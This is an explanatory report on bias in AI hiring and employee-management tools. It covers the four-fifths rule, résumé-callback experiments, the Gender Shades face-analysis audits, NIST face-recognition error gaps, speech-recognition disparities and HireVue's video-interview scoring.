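# Bias in AI Tools for Hiring and Managing Employees

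## What do AI hiring and management tools do, and what counts as bias?

Employers use software to decide who sees a job advertisement, which applicants get an interview, and how to schedule, rate, reward and discipline the people they hire. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote, and some uses artificial intelligence (AI). The AI tools include programs that learned from data how to score people and, more recently, language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read an application and assess it. Bias here means that a tool treats people differently, or produces different results for them, according to sex, race, age, disability or another trait that discrimination law protects. Researchers have found bias against women and minorities in some tools and in their favour in others, so a finding about one tool, task or measure may not apply to another.

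### From the advertisement to the dismissal

A woman looking for work in a large company's call centre may be affected by software twice before she applies. First, the employer may use a language model to write the job posting from a few notes about the job. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, lists writing job postings among the most common recruiting uses of AI, along with matching résumés and scheduling interviews. An advertising platform then uses the posting, the employer's budget and its own data about its users to choose who sees the advertisement. If it does not choose her, she never becomes an applicant, so later comparisons of applicants will not include her.

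A résumé screener takes in an applicant's résumé and the job description and returns a score, a rank or a yes or no. Older screeners learn from past applications, which the employer supplies along with the ratings people gave them, and find which features went with high ratings. A language model can work without these examples, from just an instruction in plain English. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built such a screener as a demonstration and ran it on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video answers. It returned a prose summary, scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation on the same scale, where 1 meant "definitely do not hire".

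Some employers also use a test. The hiring platform Pymetrics has applicants play online games (Curry, *Stanford Study*, 2026). The employer then receives a label for each applicant, either "recommend" or "do not recommend" (Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, 2026).

For the recorded interview, our applicant answers questions alone in front of her camera. Speech-to-text software transcribes her answers, and a second program scores the transcript. Some products have also scored the voice or face. Transcription errors carry over into the scoring because the second program scores the words in the transcript, whether or not she said them.

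A person usually makes the final offer, with the tool's output as advice, but the tool can still make much of the decision. For example, if a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 2,000 ranked résumés, the software has in effect rejected the other 1,950 applicants.

Once she has the job, she encounters algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen such uses. Instruction tools allocate shifts, tasks and clients. Monitoring tools can log her working hours, speed, location, tone on calls and even how alert she seems. Evaluation tools set her targets, place her on a leaderboard, and reward or sanction her performance. In a call centre, the monitoring data would naturally feed the evaluation, so a score for her tone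 of voice would become part of her performance rating.

There is little evidence on the last two stages, promotion and dismissal. A promotion tool would take in ratings, length of service and skills and return a ranked list of candidates, but the OECD's list of fifteen uses does not include promotion, and SHRM puts talent management among the areas where employers have adopted AI least. The closest use to dismissal on the OECD's list is software that sanctions poor performance, which 14% of firms across the six countries use, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance. Promotion and dismissal decisions would both draw on the earlier ratings, so they would carry over any bias in them.

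### How common the tools are

The best recent US figures come from SHRM's December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals. Of these, 39% said their human-resources function already used AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. The 39% figure rises to 60% among organisations with 5,000 or more employees. Stanford HAI reports a far higher figure, that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank job seekers. The two sources are hard to reconcile unless Stanford HAI's figure is based largely on big companies or counts any automated filter as AI. SHRM's figure is safer to use because its sample, date and question are known.

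Management software looks more widespread than hiring software, though partly because of how the OECD counted it. In the United States, 90% of managers told the OECD that their firm had at least one of the fifteen tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD counted any firm with a program that allocates shifts, whether or not the program used AI. Using a narrower measure, Desmarais (2025) reported that one in four European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI.

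### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose the call centre's résumé screener reads 350 applications, 200 from men and 150 from women, and advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates that the tool advances, so here it is 60/200, or 30%, for men and 33/150, or 22%, for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

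22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. This screener's ratio is below 0.8. Selecting three more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8 (36 of 150 is 24%), and selecting twelve more instead of three would have made the rates equal. With a pool this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time, which is one reason a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, was preparing to withdraw them in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

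The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the inputs is harder, and that choice alone can determine whether a tool passes or fails. A screener that returns scores has no selection rate until somebody chooses a cutoff. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only applicants with the top score of 5 as selected, their model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. When they included scores of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and at a cutoff of 3 the rates were nearly equal. They warn that the estimates are imprecise, but the model and applications were the same at all three cutoffs.

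The choice of which jobs to count together matters just as much. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for many employers. The recommendations passed the four-fifths test when all positions were pooled, but often failed it when each position was tested separately. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the recommendations failed the test for Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. According to Stanford HAI's summary, a tool might recommend Black applicants often for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and the average of the two would look fine.

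Ratios also multiply from one stage to the next. If women advance at 0.9 times the men's rate at each of four stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. An employer that checks each tool separately would miss the overall gap.

### Who was qualified?

Selection rates don't account for who could do the job, but group error rates do. A group error rate is the share of a group's members about whom the tool is wrong, such as the share of qualified applicants it rejects. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 60 men and 33 women. If 80 of the men who applied were qualified and the tool advanced 56 of them, it wrongly rejected 30% of qualified men. If 60 of the women who applied were qualified and it advanced 30 of them, it wrongly rejected 50% of qualified women, which looks bad. But if only 40 of the women were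 qualified and it advanced 28 of them, it wrongly rejected 30% of qualified women, the same as for men, even though the impact ratio is still 0.73.

An impact ratio alone cannot distinguish a skewed tool from a difference between the pools of applicants, a limit that Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge for their own figures. Error rates are hard to measure in practice because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and a manager's later rating of the people they hired may also be biased. Which measure of fairness to prefer is much debated, and is better discussed with the methods of auditing.

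### Treatment, impact and proxies

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and most disputes about AI tools depend on which one is at issue. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice selects one group less often without adequate job-related justification. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) gives an example of each from the EEOC's 2019 cases. In one, the agency alleged disparate treatment after employees at two branches of a retail chain told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, it sued a trucking company, alleging that the company's physical abilities test, which everyone had to take, had a disparate impact on women.

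A screener that scores the same résumé lower under a woman's name treats her differently because of her sex. One that marks down employment gaps applies the same rule to everyone, but may still reject more women if more women have gaps. Whether that is unlawful depends largely on whether gaps are relevant to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that machine scoring of résumés should face the legal test that has always applied to screening devices, which is whether they measure what the job requires.

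Deleting an applicant's sex or race from the file does not rule out bias, because other details can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of information, such as a hobby or attendance at a women's college, that reveals a protected trait. Names and pronouns are even stronger proxies. Gaebler and colleagues changed these and similar details in applications, then told language models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

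### How people decide without the tools

Human recruiters also discriminate, and economists have measured how much, mainly through correspondence experiments. Researchers submit job applications that are identical except for a cue to gender or race, usually the name. Often they instead vary the résumés a little and assign the names at random, so that the applications match on average. They usually report the result as a callback gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two groups' applications that advance to an interview.

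In the best-known of these experiments, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Half the résumés had White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The addresses were also assigned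 at random, and those in richer or Whiter neighbourhoods brought more callbacks whatever the name. An address can therefore serve as a proxy when people screen résumés, just as it can when software does.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several limits of their study. It measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. The study also used only newspaper advertisements, which were just one way of finding work even in 2001.

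Kline and colleagues ran a much larger version starting in 2019, with a break for the pandemic. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US employers through the companies' own hiring websites. Within 30 days, the employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Adjusted for other résumé details, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. The contact rate for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points lower than for younger applicants. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average.

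Much of the difference between the 50% and 9% gaps comes from the denominators, since 3.2 points is half of 6.45%, while 2.1 points is about 9% of 23%. Some of the difference may be real, because very large firms may discriminate less, as Kline and colleagues suggest. Expressed as impact ratios, the results are 0.67 and 0.92, so only the first falls below the four-fifths threshold. The gap in the second, larger experiment is still evidence of disparate treatment, because the names were assigned at random, and the law does not allow even a modest amount of disparate treatment. When a study of an AI tool reports only a percentage difference, it is worth looking for the underlying rates.

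The averages also hide differences between firms and between groups of applicants. In the larger experiment, the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, and expected no more than 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. The effect of a woman's name was 1.4 points more favourable for White applicants than for Black applicants. Only an intersectional analysis, which reports results for combinations of traits instead of one trait at a time, would show that difference.

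### Why the human baseline matters

For most employers, the alternative to an AI screening tool is a human recruiter, and these experiments suggest how that recruiter would behave. A tool that favoured White names by one percentage point on matched applications would be biased and ought to be fixed. But Black applicants would lose about half as many callbacks to it as they did to the average firm in the larger experiment, so going back to human screening could leave them worse off. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made a similar comparison in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, giving matched applications to fourteen language models. The oldest, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the human gap. None of the newer ones significantly favoured White names.

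The baseline may not be purely human, since hiring websites can contain screening software. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which outside company's software ran the site. This suggests that algorithms did not cause the differences between firms, though it does not rule them out. A tool may also add to human judgment instead of replacing it. If a recruiter picks from the software's shortlist, the applicant has to get past both, so a ratio of 0.95 for the tool and 0.92 for the recruiter multiply to about 0.87.

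Scale is the more serious worry, because an applicant rejected by a prejudiced recruiter can try another company, but several employers may use the same vendor's model. Stanford HAI reports that people who applied to several positions screened by the same vendor were more likely to be rejected by all of them than if each employer had decided independently. The same researchers ran that check on the data from the 108-firm experiment and did not find more of these across-the-board rejections than independent decisions would produce. A tool could therefore have a smaller average gap than human recruiters and still shut particular people out more completely.

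Both experiments also end at the first contact from an employer. They didn't measure how human managers rate, monitor, promote or dismiss employees, so if software rates one group of employees lower, these experiments can't be used to check whether human managers do the same.

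## What did the gender-bias audits of commercial face analysis find?

In the spring of 2017, three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with anyone else. Two of the three mislabelled more than a third of these women, while all three mislabelled fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published these results in *Gender Shades* the following February. By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps.

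The companies sold the three programs as components for other firms' products, so any errors could pass into those products. None of the three was a hiring tool, and few employers have a reason to guess an applicant's gender from her face, but some use other face software, for example to check a worker's identity or to read emotion in a video. The audit was probably the first of its kind to report results by gender and skin type together. The arguments that followed it, about cutoffs, test data and which task a test covers, come up again with hiring tools.

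### How the audit worked

A gender classifier finds the face in a photograph and labels it male or female. Measuring its accuracy for different groups requires photographs of enough people in each group, which the existing test sets lacked. In IJB-A, a US government test set of 500 public figures, 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women held a large share of the seats in all six parliaments. Most people have darker skin in the three African countries and lighter skin in the three Nordic ones. The portraits were already public, and most showed a cooperative person facing the camera, so the set was an easy test.

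A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly so that an error of one step would seldom matter. The scale is coarse at the darker end, since three of its six types cover people who would be seen as White. Buolamwini and Gebru still preferred it to race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin tone can vary widely within one category, as it does among Black Americans. They labeled gender based on each person's name, title and appearance. The products offered only two gender labels, so the audit could not address how they treat transgender people.

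In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They wanted a Chinese product because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on faces from their own region.

### What the averages left out

The table gives the share of each group that each classifier mislabelled. The group sizes come from the percentages in the paper.

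| | Everyone (1,270) | Darker-skinned women (271) | Darker-skinned men (318) | Lighter-skinned women (296) | Lighter-skinned men (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the classifiers were right 88% to 94% of the time. Microsoft's was right 93.7% of the time but failed on one darker-skinned woman in five, and a customer could not have learned this from the overall figure. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

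Analyzing the results by gender or skin color alone would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, each little more than half the rate for darker-skinned women. A 2015 US government test that Buolamwini and Gebru cite had already found that nine algorithms were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's. Analyzing gender and skin color together further showed that the errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women.

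The three products also had different patterns of error. Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so skin type made a difference only among women. IBM's classifier did worse on darker skin for both sexes. Even for darker-skinned women, it was right 65.3% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page describes some results as only "a little over 30 percent correct", apparently confusing the error rate with the accuracy.

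### Checking the paper's arithmetic

The paper labels its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", which would change what the error rates mean if the label were correct. For women, positive predictive value is the share of faces labelled female that are women's, not the share of women who are labelled correctly. A classifier that labelled one woman female and everyone else male would have a positive predictive value of 100% for women, despite mislabelling every other woman.

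The figures add up only if they are shares of each group. On that reading, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women, 19 of the 318 darker-skinned men, 5 of the 296 lighter-skinned women and none of the 385 lighter-skinned men:

56 + 19 + 5 + 0 = 80, and 80 ÷ 1,270 = 6.3%

This matches the overall error rate in the paper. The lighter-skinned faces provide a second check. The classifier labelled all 385 men and 5 of the women as male, so 385 of its 390 "male" labels, or 98.7%, were correct. That figure is the positive predictive value, but the paper reports it as the "true positive rate". The true positive rate is the share of men labelled male, which was 100%.

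Buolamwini and Gebru therefore seem to have swapped the two labels. Their commentary fits this explanation, because they take the high "true positive rates" for women to mean that a female label is more likely to be right than a male one. The apparent swap doesn't affect the main finding, because 20.8% is still the share of darker-skinned women whom Microsoft's classifier labelled male. The same calculation works for IBM, to within rounding. For Face++, it gives about ten fewer errors than the printed 10.0% implies. Rounding can't explain that gap, but ten errors among 1,270 faces would not change the overall pattern.

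### Were the photographs to blame?

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. Since 87% of the lighter-skinned people sat in the European parliaments, poor photographs could have produced the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking at South Africa alone. Its 437 portraits were the most consistent in pose and lighting, had a resolution comparable to the European ones, and included 91 of people with lighter skin.

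The gap remained among the South Africans. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no other South Africans. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%, close to their rates in the full set. All three products correctly labelled all of the lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only about 27 of them. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right by luck about 6% of the time. The true error rate for this group may therefore not be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 24%.

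Darker skin alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the roughly 192 darker-skinned South African men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. They could not check this because none of the companies described its training data. They also expected higher error rates on less controlled pictures, presumably including an applicant's webcam video.

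### What happened after the companies were named

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through new versions of the companies' software in August 2018. They also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller face-recognition company Kairos.

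The error rate for darker-skinned women fell at all three named companies, from 20.8% to about 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% at Face++, and from 34.7% to about 17% at IBM. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and accuracy for lighter-skinned men did not decline, so the companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness, at least on this task. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while neither company's product made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

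More varied training data probably explains much of the improvement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft made its gains by balancing its datasets. But collecting such data can cause other problems. IBM later built a more diverse set of faces from photos on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had no chance to consent.

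Raji and Buolamwini credit the public naming for the improvement, but their comparison can't show that it was the cause. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they may have been improving just as fast as the named companies. In a reply reprinted by MIT Media Lab, IBM said it had been working on a more accurate service for nine months. That work would have begun well before IBM received the results, so publicity may have sped up the new version but did not prompt it. The companies may also have tuned their products to these particular faces. The auditors did not give them the portraits, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set from public websites, and IBM ran its own replication.

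*Saving Face*, a later retest, compared classifiers on a new set of face photographs called CelebSET. Its results make both the improvement and the effect of naming more believable.

*Saving Face* (2020) found a gap between the best-served and worst-served groups of 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.10 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. Amazon's gap had fallen from 31 points to 0.50 after the follow-up audit named the company, though the two audits used different photographs.

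The improvement did not extend to everything the companies sold. Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested, but *Saving Face* found large gaps on other tasks. An employer asking a vendor about bias should therefore request results for the specific task it is paying for.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which was then selling its face software, Rekognition, to police forces, disputed the follow-up audit. It mainly objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which attaches labels such as "female" to a face, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. It argued that results for one could not show how accurate the other was. It also complained that the auditors had used an out-of-date version of Rekognition. Buolamwini replied that if a company sells one face product with a proven bias,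 its other face products are unlikely to be free of bias.

Amazon was right that the tasks differ, and a 31.4% error rate in labelling gender does not mean that 31.4% of police searches go wrong. But the finding about gender classification still stands. The complaint about the version is also weak, since a newer release cannot change how the August 2018 product performed for customers using it. Buolamwini's reply is a good reason to test the other products, but it cannot replace those tests.

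The Federation of American Scientists describes a separate study in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Rekognition's matching. The software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence cutoff at its default of 80%, although the documentation recommended 99% for police work. It added that the mix of people in the police photographs could have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that a product that is inaccurate at its default setting is dangerous, especially when it comes with little guidance.

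IBM's replication shows how much a confidence cutoff can change a reported error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women with its new classifier, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Both figures can be correct, because the auditors counted every face that got a label, while IBM left out the harder cases by counting only faces for which the classifier's confidence was above 99%. In the 2017 version, confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would have left more of them without an answer, which could be as bad for a job applicant as a wrong one.

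### Recognising a person is a different task

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a string of numbers, calculates how similar two strings are, and reports a match if the score is above a cutoff. Verification compares one face with one stored photograph, as when unlocking a phone, while identification compares one face with a whole gallery. The software can make a false match, by matching photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, by failing to match two photographs of the same person. Neither error depends on whether the software can label the person's gender correctly.

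NIST, the US standards agency, has measured these errors on a far larger scale than any audit of gender classifiers. Its 2019 report covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. In verification, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White faces, depending on the algorithm.

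The gaps are still large. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which last updated its results in March 2025, sets each algorithm's cutoff so that it makes about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then counts false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For the best-performing algorithm, according to the Federation of American Scientists, false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly one in 50 and one in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was:

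- about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans
- about 4.6 times as high for women as for men
- about 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35

*Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026), gives a similar example. A 2023 algorithm made one false match in about 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Grother also notes that some Chinese algorithms make few false matches on Chinese faces, which fits the idea that training data accounts for part of the difference.

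The most extreme ratios deserve some caution. The most narrowly defined groups have the least data, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the noise worse. Country of birth is only a rough stand-in for race, and cameras and record-keeping differ between countries. If an official files one person's photograph under two names, a correct match will count as a false one. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap his company sees in practice is about a factor of 1.5. He has an obvious interest in a low number, but he may have data that outsiders lack.

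False non-matches, the errors that would lock an employee out of a time clock, vary much less between groups. They depend heavily on the picture. NIST warns that poor lighting can make them more common for dark-skinned people, and a badly adjusted camera can do the same for very tall or short people. Its tests use airport immigration photographs, so the gaps could be wider for selfies taken in a dim stockroom.

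With a gallery, the chance of a false match also depends on who is in it. As an approximation, it equals the number of people in the gallery multiplied by the false match rate for each comparison. In an example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. To keep the sum simple, the groups are never confused with each other. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of them in the gallery, gives:

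1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200 false matches for the first group

1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 false matches for the second group

The algorithm is 100 times worse for the first group, but that group experiences only 25 times as many errors because fewer of its members are in the gallery. An employer therefore can't take its own error rates directly from NIST's table.

Vendors can narrow these gaps, but not all of them have. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other companies had mixed results. These gaps are relative, so an algorithm can make fewer errors for everyone while the ratio between groups stays the same or gets worse.

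### Where the products stand now

The best-known figure from the first audit is the 34.7% error rate for IBM's service. IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020 and shut that service down. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that infer gender, age and emotion. Its 20.8% error rate had been out of date since 2018, when a new version reduced it to about 1.5%.

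NIST's current face-analysis tests do not cover gender classification, though gender classifiers remain on sale. Grother lists the tests as age estimation, photo quality and the detection of two kinds of fraud. Age estimation is the closest to gender classification, and its errors still differ by sex, sometimes to men's disadvantage. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that one leading algorithm had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. The half-point gap for Amazon's gender classifier dates from January 2020, too long ago to show how the current version performs.

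## Do tools that interpret speech and faces disadvantage applicants and workers?

Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In the best-known test, published in 2020, it made almost twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, and it seems to do far worse with deaf speakers. Software that checks workers' faces can also wrongly reject them. It is harder to establish whether these mistakes have kept anyone from getting or keeping a job, because employers and vendors hold most of the records needed to find out.

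### How an answer becomes a score

HireVue, a US company, sells software that records videos of applicants answering set questions. About 700 companies used it in 2021, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). In *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology*, Zuloaga (2021), who was HireVue's chief data scientist, gave the company's own account of how the automated scoring worked at the time.

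First, a speech-recognition program from another company, Rev.ai, transcribed the recording. A language model called RoBERTa, which HireVue had adjusted using data from job interviews, then turned the text into numbers that represented its meaning. A final model used those numbers to score qualities such as adaptability and willingness to learn. HireVue tuned the scores to come close to the ratings trained people gave interviews on a fixed scale.

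Suppose an applicant for a call-centre job describes dealing with an angry customer: "When she shouted I stayed calm and offered a refund." The software writes: "When she shouted I stayed home and offered a friend." Researchers measure such mistakes with the word error rate, which compares the software's text with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

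The word error rate here is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. But the two misheard words carried most of the evidence that the applicant had handled the customer well, so a model scoring the text would probably mark her down. If the software had misheard "when" and "a" instead, the word error rate would be the same and her score might not change. A lower score also matters only if it crosses some cutoff. HireVue generally showed applicants to employers in tiers, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, so a small drop would hurt only an applicant near the edge of a tier.

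Having a person do the scoring doesn't remove the problem. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the automated scores in early 2021, while the rest had people review the videos. Reviewers may see automatic subtitles or a transcript. In an experiment in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), subtitle errors lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. The speaker's accent had no detectable effect, possibly because of how the experiment varied it. An accent could still hurt an applicant indirectly, because earlier research cited in the paper found more transcription errors in video interviews for people with non-standard accents.

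### How often the software mishears people

For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers in five places in the United States. They cut the recordings into short clips and matched clips from Black and White speakers by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip.

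The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. At those rates, the transcript of a 200-word interview answer would contain 70 errors for a Black speaker and 38 for a White speaker. All five products had a large gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate overall, had a higher error rate for Black speakers (0.27) than Apple's, the least accurate, had for White speakers (0.23).

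Black men had the highest error rate, at 0.41, followed by Black women at 0.30, White men at 0.21 and White women at 0.17. The software made more errors for men than for women of the same race, whereas the early audits of face analysis found the most errors for darker-skinned women. The averages also understate how often the software failed badly. If a transcript is useless once its error rate passes 0.5, the software produced useless transcripts for 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of White speakers.

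Koenecke and colleagues' results suggest that the gap comes from the part of the software that matches sounds to words, because it was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since Google's included about 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those White speakers used. Word order did not explain it either, at least on average. The researchers could not inspect the companies' own language models, but Black speakers' sentences were easier for three public ones to predict.

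Dialect explains some of the variation in error rates among Black speakers. Their median error rate was 0.38 in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, but 0.20 in Rochester, New York. The Rochester rate was close to the 0.18 and 0.15 for White speakers at the two California sites. Clips from Princeville had about four times as many features of African American Vernacular English per word as clips from Rochester. An employer using this software would therefore disadvantage some Black applicants much more than others, and a comparison by race alone would not show this difference.

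The study has limits as evidence about hiring. The recordings of Black and White speakers came from two separate collections, so differences in sound quality could have contributed to the gap. The low error rate in Rochester, which belongs to the same collection as Princeville, suggests that sound quality does not explain the whole gap. The recordings were also of informal conversation, and people may speak more formally in a job interview.

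The figures are old too. By September 2021, Zuloaga was reporting word error rates below 10% for HireVue's new transcription service, and said that 20% to 25% had been standard a few years earlier. HireVue's tests of non-native speakers with various accents also gave "highly accurate results", but the announcement included no error rates for separate groups. The average error rate can be low even when one group's rate is much higher. If 3% of users have an error rate of 50% and everyone else has a rate of 5%, the average is 6.4%.

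That example may be close to the truth for deaf speakers. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed against HireVue and one of its customers, cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues. According to the complaint, the study found that several systems did ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got half their words wrong on average. If both figures refer to word error rates, the systems got about 5% of words wrong for hearing speakers. Deaf speakers would then have benefited little from recent gains in accuracy.

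Zuloaga told Wired in 2021 that HireVue checked its scores for bias by gender, race and age, but that it might be harder to know whether a stutter affected a score. Checking requires a record of who stutters, and enough of those people to compare. Until later that year, HireVue's models also used pauses and changes in tone, so a stutter could have affected a score even when the transcript was perfect. The company then dropped both from new models because they added little to the predictions.

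### HireVue and facial expressions

HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces as well. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US non-profit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. EPIC's *In re HireVue* sets out the allegations, including that the company falsely denied using facial recognition and that its tools were unproven and prone to bias. HireVue denied breaking the law.

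The company stopped using facial analysis in new models in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, attributed the decision to internal research, which found that visual information added little once the software could analyse language well. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged that the public outcry also contributed. He told Wired that facial analysis had added some value for customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern". Neither explanation is an admission of bias, and the withdrawal does not show that there was any.

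The company's own figures leave open whether its models scored some applicants unfairly in the years before. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Those figures measure how much the data improved predictions, not how much an applicant's face could change her score. Zuloaga explained to SHRM that people's words and facial movements usually go together. A model could therefore rely heavily on faces and still predict almost as well without them. But applicants whose words and facial movements don't go together, such as people with partial facial paralysis, could have lost points for no good reason.

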